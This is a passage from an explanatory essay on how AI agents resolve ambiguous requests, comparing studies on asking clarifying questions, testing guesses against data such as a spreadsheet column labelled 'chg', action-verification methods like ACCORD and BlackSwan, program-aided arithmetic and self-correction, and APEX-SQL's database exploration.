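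Pu and colleagues did answer their agents' questions, using a language model that was given the missing details to simulate the user. They built 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tasks alone and 78% when it could ask. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and the share it solved rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts and did not improve, though it already solved 79% of the tasks without asking.

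They also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. When told the user was waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and gained 25.6 points of partial credit. When told the user was a very busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no such note, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. Going from 124 questions to 186 brought 6.6 more points, while going from 186 to 266 brought only 2.3. When told the user was busy, the model seems to have saved its questions for the gaps that mattered most, roughly as the decision rule recommends.

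Replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could be more harmful than deleting it. Agents given the vague phrase often made confident wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail sometimes prompted them to ask. An abbreviation like "chg" is probably harmful in the same way, because it looks like information.

In database work too, each extra question tends to help less. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 unclear requests, which averaged 3.6 ambiguities that called for the user's help. The model answered 22.8% correctly in a single attempt, and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user. Even then, it covered an average of only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities. On 40% of the requests, it answered correctly without asking about every ambiguity.

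Making the model ask more questions improved its accuracy, but many of the questions weren't useful. Accuracy was 64.9% when Li and colleagues told it to ask two questions and 88.9% when they told it to ask ten. In the longer interviews, an average of 4.8 questions concerned a real ambiguity, 2.9 concerned something unimportant, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

When told to plan its questions first, the model also asked fewer than it had planned, averaging 4.1 planned and 3.3 asked. Li and colleagues propose PlanPool, which keeps the planned questions in a separate list and blocks the final answer until the model has asked or deliberately dropped each one. PlanPool raised accuracy from 74.3% to 81.3%, and the number of questions from 2.3 to 4.2, compared with letting the model ask freely. On a second, harder set of requests, accuracy was 67.1% with either method.

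Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how the penalty for asking compares with the penalty for a wrong answer. The worked example sets these at 2 and 10. The 1.9 extra questions would therefore add 3.8 in penalties and avoid about 0.7 from wrong answers. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to be more than 50 to justify them, unless the user could deal with several questions at once.

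Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, try to measure skill at asking questions separately from skill at using the answers. They converted six datasets, containing 8,380 unclear database requests, to a common format. A small model, Qwen3-8B, asked the questions, and a second model wrote the SQL. On one dataset, the success rate was 26.3% with no questions, 66.7% with the small model's questions, and 86.2% when the second model received every clarification. On another, even full clarification made little difference because the SQL was too hard to write. On average across the six datasets, the small model uncovered 68% of the ambiguities, but only 28% of its questions uncovered anything new. A larger model might well ask better questions.

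These gains all depend on simulated users, which can be too helpful. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested this by showing the asking model a different, randomly chosen request, so its questions should have been mostly useless. On one dataset, the questions still counted as uncovering about 71% of the ambiguities when the simulated user was built on the model Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 10% when it was built on Qwen3-14B. Real people are probably less helpful, and some won't know the answers.

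### Could the data have settled it?

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the ambiguity by removing something the user had said. The data usually couldn't supply the missing information, so the results are better evidence about asking than about checking a term like chg.

Li and colleagues tested how having more data affects a model's handling of requests like these. In one version of their experiment, the model received all the information about the database at the start instead of having to look it up. Its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.6%, and it asked slightly fewer questions. Accuracy also fell on the other two sets of requests. The researchers suspect that the extra information made the model confident enough to stop asking. An ideal reasoner would still have asked, since nothing in the database could show, for example, how the user wanted products ranked.

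Agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment may have made a similar mistake. When the context was vague or missing, they used about 67,000 more tokens (word fragments that models read and write) per run than with complete instructions, and still usually failed. One plausible reason is that they were comparing possible data sources when they had no information showing which one the user wanted.

In other cases, an agent can fill in the missing information itself. Pu and colleagues sorted their tasks by the kind of information missing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91.7% of the tool-use tasks that lacked background, such as jargon or an unstated convention, without asking, and asking added nothing. When the task lacked an input, such as which file or database to use, the model solved 40.8% alone, and asking added 42.9 points. The first group seems to have contained only about a dozen tasks, so the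 contrast is suggestive at best.

Some gaps in a request need neither a check nor a question. Gomm and colleagues point out that convention settles many of them. For example, "the highest mountain" means the highest in the world. Asking has almost no value in such cases, or when the user is happy to leave a choice to the system, as in their Copenhagen example.

For the rest, Wen and colleagues argue that agents need to distinguish uncertainty that more searching could resolve from information that only the user has. With a spreadsheet, the model can often do this by considering whether the two readings would imply different numbers in the file. If they would, as with chg, it should check the file. If they wouldn't, as when the user asks how fast "we" are growing, it should ask the user or give both figures.

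### The case against checking everything

Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan (2026), in *Sophrosyne*, argue that agents inspect more of a database than they need to. Many database services first show an agent only a list of table names, then let it inspect tables one at a time. The researchers gave three models 157 questions through such an interface and compared the number of times an agent inspected a table's structure with the number of tables in the correct query. The agents made up to 65% more inspections than necessary, and changing the models' reasoning effort made little difference.

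The extra exploration cost money, and the agents sometimes included irrelevant tables in their queries. Jivrajani and colleagues therefore had the database return a list of tables that were probably irrelevant. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 30.6% to 34.4%, and a perfect list raised it to 37.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 41.4% to 42.7% with the database's list and to 45.9% with a perfect list, which also cut the text the model had to process by 23%.

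This is weaker evidence against checking than it first appears. The gain from 30.6% to 34.4% amounts to six questions. The count of necessary inspections also relies on hindsight, since an agent may have to open some irrelevant tables to find out which ones matter. And the models may have done better because the list of irrelevant tables gave them useful information, rather than because they inspected less data. Still, like Li and colleagues' results, these suggest that irrelevant data can mislead a model.

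Developers have run into a different problem, redundant checking. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 says that the model verifies its own work without prompting. It advises developers to delete verification instructions, such as one to include a final verification step, and older scaffolds that add separate verification steps. It says that doing so saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The guide also recommends telling the model to consult the user only if different readings of the request would lead to materially different results, which is a rough version of the value-of-information rule.

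The advice is specific to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as an exception in its general guide. For other models, Anthropic says that asking the model to check its answer before finishing "catches errors reliably", especially in coding and math. But it also warns that telling Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt" makes it use the tool too often, and suggests telling it to use the tool when doing so would improve its understanding of the problem.

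The worked example shows why a second check is usually much less useful than the first. The first check takes 0.2 and saves 3.8 by cutting the chance of error from 40% to 2%. A second check that also took 0.2 could save at most that much, so it would bring no net gain. It would save even less if it repeated the first calculation, because it would probably repeat any mistake in it. So a developer can reasonably tell a model to compare an unexplained heading with the data once before describing it, without also telling it to verify everything it writes.

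## Designing a check that could prove the guess wrong

A little arithmetic is enough to check the readings of "chg" against the sales table. Revenue was 240 in December 2024 and 216 in January 2025, so the change from the previous month would be −24/240, or −10.0%. Revenue was 200 in January 2024, so the change from a year earlier would be 16/200, or 8.0%.

| | January 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025 |
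|---|---|---|---|
| chg in the file | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Percentage change on the previous month | −10.0 | 6.9 | −9.5 |
| Percentage change on the same month a year earlier | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Absolute change on the previous month | −24 | 15 | −22 |
| Absolute change on the same month a year earlier | 16 | 21 | 19 |

Only the percentage change from a year earlier matches every row to the decimal place. The guess that chg is the change from the previous month is wrong in all three rows.

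The blank cells also suggest that chg is a yearly change. The column is blank for February and March 2024, although the file has the previous month's revenue for both. A yearly change would need revenue from 2023, which the file doesn't contain. This is weaker evidence, because the company may not have started filling in the column until 2025.

Suppose the model had instead checked whether the numbers in the column are plausible percentages. They are plausible under either percentage reading, and also as absolute changes, since a rise of 8 or 10 is not unusual for a company with revenue of about 200. So this check can't distinguish between any of the readings. It is also dangerous, because the model could then truthfully write that it had looked at the data and found them consistent with a monthly change.

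Even a good check can fail to distinguish between guesses on some rows. If revenue in January 2024 had been 100, a rise of 8 and a rise of 8% would have been equal. A loose tolerance causes the same problem. A model that accepted any number within four points would accept the monthly reading in February, when that reading predicts 6.9 and the column has 10.0.

The match can't distinguish "change on the same month a year earlier" from "change on the same month of 2024", because every row with a chg is from 2025. The two will give identical numbers until the file includes 2026. The match also doesn't show whether revenue is net of returns, because the arithmetic would work out whether the company calculated chg from net or gross revenue.

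### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule shows why only differing predictions carry any weight. Write $M$ for the monthly percentage reading, $Y$ for the yearly one and $E$ for the result of a check. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(Y \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(Y)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid Y)}.$$

The left side is the odds between the two readings after the check. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the check, and the last one, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result was under each reading.

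Suppose the heading alone gives odds of 2 to 1 for the monthly reading over the yearly one. A check that the column contains plausible percentage changes would pass, say, 98% of the time under either reading. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 1 however often the model repeats the check.

Comparing the figures with the revenue column is a much stronger test. If the yearly reading is right, the column should match the yearly figures unless someone has mistyped or revised a number, so the probability of a match is, say, 95%. If the monthly reading is right, a column of 8.0, 10.0 and 10.0 would require a bizarre error, with a probability of, say, one in a thousand. The column is therefore about 950 times as likely under the yearly reading, and the odds are now about 475 to 1 in favor of that reading. These probabilities are invented, but large changes to them would not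 alter the conclusion.

The blank cells fall in between. If such blanks were 90% likely under the yearly reading and 30% likely under the monthly one, finding them would move the odds from 2 to 1 for the monthly reading to 3 to 2 against it. That shift justifies looking further but is hardly enough for a plain assertion.

People often choose checks that would give the same result whether their guess is right or wrong. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes studies in which volunteers had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts both accept the premise of the question and give similar answers, so the volunteers learned little.

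Bayes' rule compares only the readings that someone has thought of. If the right one isn't among them, a check may pick out the least bad of the wrong ones. An exact match in three rows gives good protection against this, though an agent that tries enough formulas will eventually find one that fits by accident.

### Positive and negative tests

A model doesn't always need to look for cases that don't fit its guess. The best-known evidence for the advice to look for them comes from Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

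The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right at their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing by two". Many of these students had tried only sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both that rule and the real one. The six successful students had tried an average of 1.79 sets that didn't fit their current idea for each set that did, compared with 0.24 for the others. After hearing that their rule was wrong, three students announced the same rule again in different words.

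For a long time psychologists took such results as evidence of a "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha think this runs two things together. A positive test examines a case that should have the property if the guess is right, and a negative test examines a case that shouldn't. Either can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the truth. Take the guess "increasing by two":

| How the guess relates to the truth | Example of the true rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
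|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | No |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| No overlap | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6, 4, 2 fits |
| Identical | Increasing by two | No | No |

The fourth case can't arise in Wason's task, because he gave the students 2, 4, 6 at the start. He had chosen a rule so broad that nearly every natural guess was too narrow. His students did badly because positive tests can't refute a guess that is too narrow, but the same habit could have worked well with a narrower rule.

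Usually a person doesn't know which row of the table they are in. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are still the better bet when the property is rare and the guess picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose both the property and the guess cover a share $p$ of all cases. Write $z^+$ for the chance that a positive test refutes the guess and $z^-$ for the chance that a negative test does. Then

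$$z^+ = \frac{1-p}{p}\, z^-,$$

so $z^+$ is larger whenever $p$ is below one half.

For example, suppose 5% of the orders in a file carry the code "R", and the model guesses that R marks fully refunded orders, which also make up 5% of the file. If half of the fully refunded orders don't carry an R, checking one fully refunded order at random has a 50% chance of refuting the guess. Checking one of the other orders has only a 2.6% chance, because few of them carry an R.

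Suppose the model guesses that R marks fully refunded orders, but it actually marks all returned orders, including exchanges. The guess is too narrow, and every fully refunded order will have an R, so checking only those orders would never reveal the mistake. Klayman and Ha point out that a test can also start from cases known to have the property. Here the model would check whether all the orders marked R got full refunds. This finds the same errors as a negative test, and usually sooner when the property is rare.

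If the whole file is available, a program can count the orders in all four combinations of R or no R and refund or no refund. The choice between positive and negative tests therefore matters mainly when an agent can look at only a few cases, for instance because it has to search emails or run an experiment for each one.

Calculating the yearly change for chg was a positive test, because it checked a prediction that the model's reading made. But it was also a severe test, because the reading predicted an exact number for each row and could easily have failed. So a model may start by testing its preferred reading, provided that the result could show that reading to be wrong.

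### Do language models look for refuting cases?

*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game. In one game, the model is given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to discover that the hidden category is animals. It proposes three items at a time and states its current guess, and a second copy of the same model reports whether the items conform. It has 20 turns, and a wrong announcement doesn't end the game. The researchers drew the opening items from a narrower category, in this case vertebrates, so that first guesses would tend to be too narrow.

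Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without a reasoning mode, found it in 41%, and GPT-5-Nano, the worst of the twelve, found it in 12%. Models that used a larger share of positive tests succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without a reasoning mode.

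The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that negative tests are better in general. Bertolazzi and colleagues say they built the games to favor negative tests. For almost all the models, the current guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns. In games where the first guess was usually too broad, the correlation might well have the opposite sign. The correlation could also arise because capable models both choose better tests and make better use of the results.

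An experiment that changes how models test their guesses is therefore more informative. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on number rules like Wason's, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. They tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they told the model to take a property of its last example and try the opposite. In the other, they told it to look for two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covered everything DAX excluded.

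For the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56% across the two prompts. For the other five, the opposites prompt raised it from about 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though it proposed far fewer examples that went against its own guess. So better testing helps, but it is only part of what determines how well a model does on this task.

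Klayman and Ha report that people given a two-rule version of Wason's task did much better while using even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated the two rules, DAX and MED, as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests on each. A model unsure what a column means can do the same by naming the rival reading and working out its predictions too, which is probably easier than thinking of ways to attack a single guess.

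Choosing a different test won't help much if the model is guessing the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat guessed at least once that the rule was about spelling, such as a shared first letter, when the answer was always a category of things.

### Looking for reasons not to act

An agent that sends messages or places orders also relies on guesses, and its mistakes can be hard to undo. Researchers have used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as email, a phone and a shop, to test two ways of checking such actions before the agent takes them. The agent carries out a user's requests by writing code that calls the apps.

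In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 30 failed AppWorld runs by GPT-5-mini. In 11 of them the agent had acted without getting the information it needed, and in 10 it had the information but overlooked it. Their system, ACCORD, pauses the agent before any action that would change something. A second model then looks for evidence that the action meets the user's constraints and rests on correct assumptions. It can reread the trace or send the apps read-only requests. It then approves or rejects the action, and approves if it can't decide.

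On AppWorld's harder "challenge" tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. When GPT-5-mini criticized and refined its own actions without consulting the apps, it completed 40.1%, slightly fewer than with no review. Jiang and colleagues found that it often rejected actions because of its own wrong assumptions about the apps. On the easier tasks, adding only an instruction to survey the apps before doing anything lowered the completion rate from 63.7% to 61.9%.

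Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, think ACCORD looks in the wrong direction. A wrong action may meet every condition that a verifier thinks to confirm, so they would have the agent search for evidence against it. Their procedure, BlackSwan, also steps in before any action that would change something:

1. Expect: the agent states what this action should accomplish, before gathering any new evidence.
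2. Suspect: it lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. It has to tie each one to a part of the code or the task, and to word it so that reading the apps' data could settle it.
3. Test: it investigates the suspicions with probes that read data but change nothing. It then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, where deferred means that no available evidence can settle it.
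4. Act or withdraw: if it has confirmed any suspicion, it withdraws the action and drafts another. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The agent gets at most three redrafts at each step, after which the last draft runs even if a suspicion stands against it.

ACCORD and BlackSwan differ on a task in which a user wants to turn off the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers have canceled by email. Both agents search for "cancel meeting" and find two emails. ACCORD's verifier searches again for "cancel", finds the same two cancellations, and approves. BlackSwan's agent suspects that someone may have canceled in other words, so it searches for phrases like "cannot make" and finds a third email, with the subject "Skip this time?". The guess that cancellations contain the word "cancel" was too narrow, and ACCORD's second search could not reveal this because it could only return emails containing that word.

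Oh and colleagues compared the systems using the model Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode on. Each agent had one worked example in its prompt, and the table gives averages over three runs. ReAct is an ordinary agent that acts without verification.

| Agent | Normal tasks completed | Challenge tasks completed | Cost per challenge task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4% | 58.4% | $0.047 |
| ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% | $0.130 |
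| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% | $0.447 |

The table probably exaggerates BlackSwan's lead. Jiang and colleagues had released no code, so Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description. Their version reached 71.9% on the challenge tasks when its prompt contained three worked examples. (Jiang and colleagues had reported 69.8% with this model.) BlackSwan is still about 13 points ahead of the rebuilt version, and it completed 81.5% of the tasks with the reasoning mode off.

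BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in several ways besides the direction of its search. For instance, its agent starts from a different prompt and matches the words of the task to the functions each app offers. A further experiment separates two of the ingredients. Oh and colleagues varied whether the verifier asked how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right, and whether it wrote its points down before looking at the evidence. These are the completion rates on the challenge tasks, with the reasoning mode off:

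| What the verifier asked | Points written down first | Points formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong gained 5.6 points when the model had to write down its suspicions first, and almost nothing when it didn't. Oh and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis before collecting data. They think a model that comes up with suspicions as it goes tends to raise the ones it expects to dismiss easily.

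Even the weakest of the four versions reached 72.6%, well above the 48.0% that ReAct completed with the reasoning mode off. So most of BlackSwan's advantage over an unverified agent seems to come from checking actions at all and from the rest of its scaffold. Looking for refutations, with the suspicions fixed beforehand, accounts for perhaps nine percentage points.

### What the extra checking costs

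BlackSwan costs more than nine times as much as ReAct on the challenge tasks, while ACCORD costs less than three times as much. But BlackSwan also completes many more tasks, so the cost per extra completed task is similar, about $1.50 for BlackSwan and $1.60 for ACCORD. With the stronger model GLM-5.3-Flash, BlackSwan raised the completion rate only from 77.5% to 83.5%, at more than $5 per extra task, and ACCORD slightly lowered it. The best current models may gain even less, and a developer would have to weigh the cost against the harm of a wrong payment or a deleted file.

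Much of the overhead comes from how often a check blocks actions. BlackSwan blocked 54.4% of the actions it examined, and ACCORD blocked 8.4%. But when an agent declared a task finished, BlackSwan objected in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that succeeded, so its objections at that point were a fairly good sign of failure. ACCORD objected in 1.8% of the failed tasks and 4.1% of the successful ones, so its objections at that point were misleading.

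The most common error with every agent was leaving out a change the user wanted. An agent that examines its proposed actions one by one can easily miss an action that was never proposed. BlackSwan partly compensates by checking, before the task ends, what the agent has not yet done. It still left out about 16 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD.

### From actions to assertions

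BlackSwan checks actions. Describing a column doesn't change the file, so an agent that followed the procedure literally would never check what chg means. In AppWorld, though, submitting a final answer counts as an action, and some tasks are questions.

One user asks whether they returned a crescent wrench this month or last. Both agents search the names of the returned products for "crescent wrench", find nothing, and prepare to answer no. ACCORD's verifier notices that the user returned a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", but approves the answer because the name doesn't include "crescent". BlackSwan's agent suspects that this could be a crescent wrench under another name. It looks up the product in the shop's catalog, which lists the product type as "crescent wrench", and changes its answer to yes. Oh and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show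 how often the procedure corrects a wrong answer.

The steps carry over to chg quite naturally. A model that starts with the monthly reading would first write down that it expects −10.0 for January 2025. It would then list its suspicions, one of which should be that chg is a yearly change, in which case January would show 8.0. The column confirms this suspicion, so the model withdraws its reading and puts the yearly one through the same procedure:

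| Suspicion about the yearly reading | What would confirm it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| chg is a difference in revenue, not a percentage | 16 in January 2025 | Dismissed |
| The formula changes partway down the column | A mismatch in a later row | Dismissed for the rows with a chg |
| The comparison is always with 2024 | Rows from 2026 | Deferred |
| Revenue includes goods that customers returned | Nothing in the table | Deferred |

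BlackSwan lets an action go ahead despite deferred suspicions, because many of them depend on what happens when the code runs, and an action such as sending a payment can't be done halfway. Assertions call for different treatment because the model can qualify them. It can say that chg is the percentage change on the same month a year earlier and, if the user is likely to care, add that it doesn't know whether revenue is net of returns.

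A single row of arithmetic rules out every reading of chg on the list except the right one, so five suspicions and dozens of probes would be excessive here. The order of the steps is more useful to borrow, because a model that has written down −10.0 before looking will have a harder time explaining away an 8.0.

The procedure does little to resolve ambiguity about the user's intent. Oh and colleagues warn that if a request has two reasonable meanings, the agent may raise the same suspicion against one draft after another, running new probes each time without settling it. They instruct the agent in its prompt to defer any suspicion based only on a different reading of the user's words. They suggest that a future version could treat a recurring suspicion as a sign that it should ask the user.

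## Running the check in code against the data

The sales table has only three rows, but a real file may have thousands, and a model that works through them in text can easily make a mistake. A short program can do the arithmetic instead, and can also read parts of the file that aren't in the model's input.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

In 2022, language models often set up a problem correctly and then miscalculated. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) therefore had a model write a Python program instead of an answer, and an ordinary interpreter ran it. In one example, someone has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes code that defines the money, the number of bagels and the price, and subtracts the total spent. The interpreter then calculates that $8 is left.

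They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in words and does the arithmetic itself. Both methods used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the programs solved 72.0% and chain-of-thought solved 65.6%. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, chain-of-thought fell to 23.1%, while the programs still solved 61.2%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model had written nearly the same reasoning for the easy and hard versions, so most of its failures were probably miscalculations. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method, which gained an average of around 12% over chain-of-thought on eight sets of math and finance questions.

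An interpreter doesn't correct what the model puts into the program. In one PAL task, the model counts the vegetables in a list of objects. It writes down each vegetable with its quantity, and the interpreter adds up the quantities. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.7%, but the model still classifies the objects, and the interpreter adds up the model's list even if it's wrong.

Gao and colleagues also ran each program only once, after the model had finished writing it. They didn't return the result to the model, so it couldn't revise its answer in response.

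### Can a model correct itself without looking?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can find their own mistakes by rereading their answers, which takes less effort than running a check. A model answered a question, criticized its answer, and answered again, with no outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

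| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, math problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, math problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2, math problems | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. So the model could often produce a better answer on a second attempt, but it couldn't identify which answers needed changing.

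Outside evidence can supply that judgment. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models consult a search engine or run a program, write a critique based on the result, and then revise. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 points when it had to make up its own evidence. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it.

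The tool made less difference when the models were correcting math programs. On word problems about tables, ChatGPT's score rose from 75.0% to 89.0% when it saw the interpreter's output, and to 87.0% when it didn't. One likely reason is that a search can return the fact the model lacks. An interpreter returns only an error message or a number, and the number doesn't show whether the program calculated the right thing.

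Newer models correct themselves better than the 2023 results suggest. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found gains on most tasks. The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which a model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a long formula is true. Such puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of the answers went from right to wrong.

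On multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Models gained more from a second look on the benchmark's subtasks where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare a second look with sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. In earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues, voting did better than a debate between copies of a model when both used the same number of responses, so some of the gains Stav and colleagues found may come from the extra computing alone.

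Other recent work is less encouraging. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models become less accurate as their self-correction gets longer, and *AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes self-correction without feedback as unreliable.

Reviewing a guess about what chg means can help if the whole table is in the model's input. The task then resembles the logic puzzles, because the model can check each possible meaning with a little arithmetic. If the model has seen only the heading, reviewing the guess gives it no new evidence, however capable the model is.

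### How APEX-SQL explores a database

A company's database is often too large to put in a model's input, so an agent has to decide what to look at. Cao and colleagues built APEX-SQL to make that decision in two stages, first choosing the relevant columns and then writing the query. Most of the steps involve a guess and a test:

1. Plan: the model breaks the question into logical steps, such as filtering, linking and counting, before it sees any table or column names. It writes two drafts and merges them. Cao and colleagues do this because a model that sees the names too early tends to pick columns that merely resemble words in the question.
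2. Prune: the model goes through the columns in batches, twice. One pass lists columns that are certainly irrelevant, and the other lists columns that might be useful.
3. Assign and test roles: the model proposes a role for each table and its columns, such as supplying the answer, filtering rows or linking two other tables. Separate agents then write three to eight small queries per table to see whether the data fit. For example, an agent might look at whether a status column contains words like "Active" or codes like 1.
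4. Synthesize: the model reviews all the findings, makes sure the chosen tables can be joined, and gives a reason for rejecting any column that an agent had marked as relevant.
5. Explore and write: a second round of small queries settles details such as date formats and blanks, guided by a library of 49 tips about common SQL mistakes. The agent then writes the query and runs it.
6. Confirm: the agent compares the query with the user's request, the plan and what it found in the data. It can go back and explore further before giving its answer.

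The pruning step leans towards keeping columns. If $B$ is a batch of columns, $D$ the columns rejected in one pass and $K$ the columns selected in the other, the system keeps

$$(B \setminus D) \cup K.$$

A column is dropped only if the model rejects it in one pass and fails to select it in the other. This matters for columns that link tables, since their names often have nothing to do with the question.

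### One column's path through the system

One task in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of large company-style databases, is to find the eight JavaScript packages in the NPM registry with the most GitHub stars, considering only the latest release of each. A model that wrote its query without first exploring the data sorted the releases by UpstreamPublishedAt, a column that looks well suited to finding the latest ones. It dropped the rows where that column was blank and got the wrong answer.

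APEX-SQL's agent first looked at ten releases and found UpstreamPublishedAt blank in all of them. Another column, SnapshotAt, didn't help because it seemed to hold the time when someone had copied the data. A third, VersionInfo, contained a number called Ordinal, and the agent decided to sort by that. It then counted the blanks in UpstreamPublishedAt and found 3,935,243 among about nine million releases, or 43.7%. After checking five more rows of VersionInfo and the format of project names in the database, it wrote a query that gave the right answer.

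This is a good advertisement for exploring, but the agent's reasoning was shakier than its result. After seeing ten blanks, it noted that the column was blank for all NPM releases, when in fact more than half had a date. If the ten rows had been a random sample, the chance of ten blanks would have been

$$0.437^{10} \approx 0.00025,$$

or about one in 4,000. They almost certainly weren't random. The query asked for any ten rows, and a database answers such a request with whichever rows it reaches first, which may all come from the same period or source.

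The mistake did no harm here, because a column that is 43.7% blank is still a poor way to find the latest release. But if the user had asked how many releases came out in 2023, an agent that checked only ten rows might have replied that the database held no dates.

The agent also never tested whether a higher Ordinal means a later release. Cao and colleagues call its last round of queries verification, but those queries showed only that the number existed. About five million releases had dates, so the agent could have tested this by checking whether Ordinal rises with the date within each package. Its interpretation was probably right, since its answer was right, but it was still a guess based on the name "Ordinal".

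### How much exploration adds

APEX-SQL's overall scores are weak evidence about the effect of exploration. On the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, an older and easier benchmark, it answered 70.7% correctly with GPT-4o, compared with 69.3% for the best earlier system that Cao and colleagues list. On Spider 2.0-Snow, it answered 53.03% of 547 questions correctly with DeepSeek-R1. DSR-SQL, which also looks at the data while writing its queries, answered 52.83%, or one question fewer, with the same model and scoring rules. DSR-SQL scored only 35.28% under an earlier, stricter version of those rules, so comparisons with older published results would be misleading.

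Cao and colleagues learned more by switching exploration off. They took 120 of the Spider questions and gave each model the correct columns, so that only the query-writing stage could differ. In a third condition, they told the models details drawn from the correct query, such as how to join the tables. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly for six of the eight models:

| Model | No exploration | Exploration | Told the details |
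|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.2 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.2 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.5 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The largest gain was 18.3 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1. Even without exploration, the models could run their queries and use the results to repair them, so the gain comes from examining the data before settling on a query, beyond the benefit of running code.

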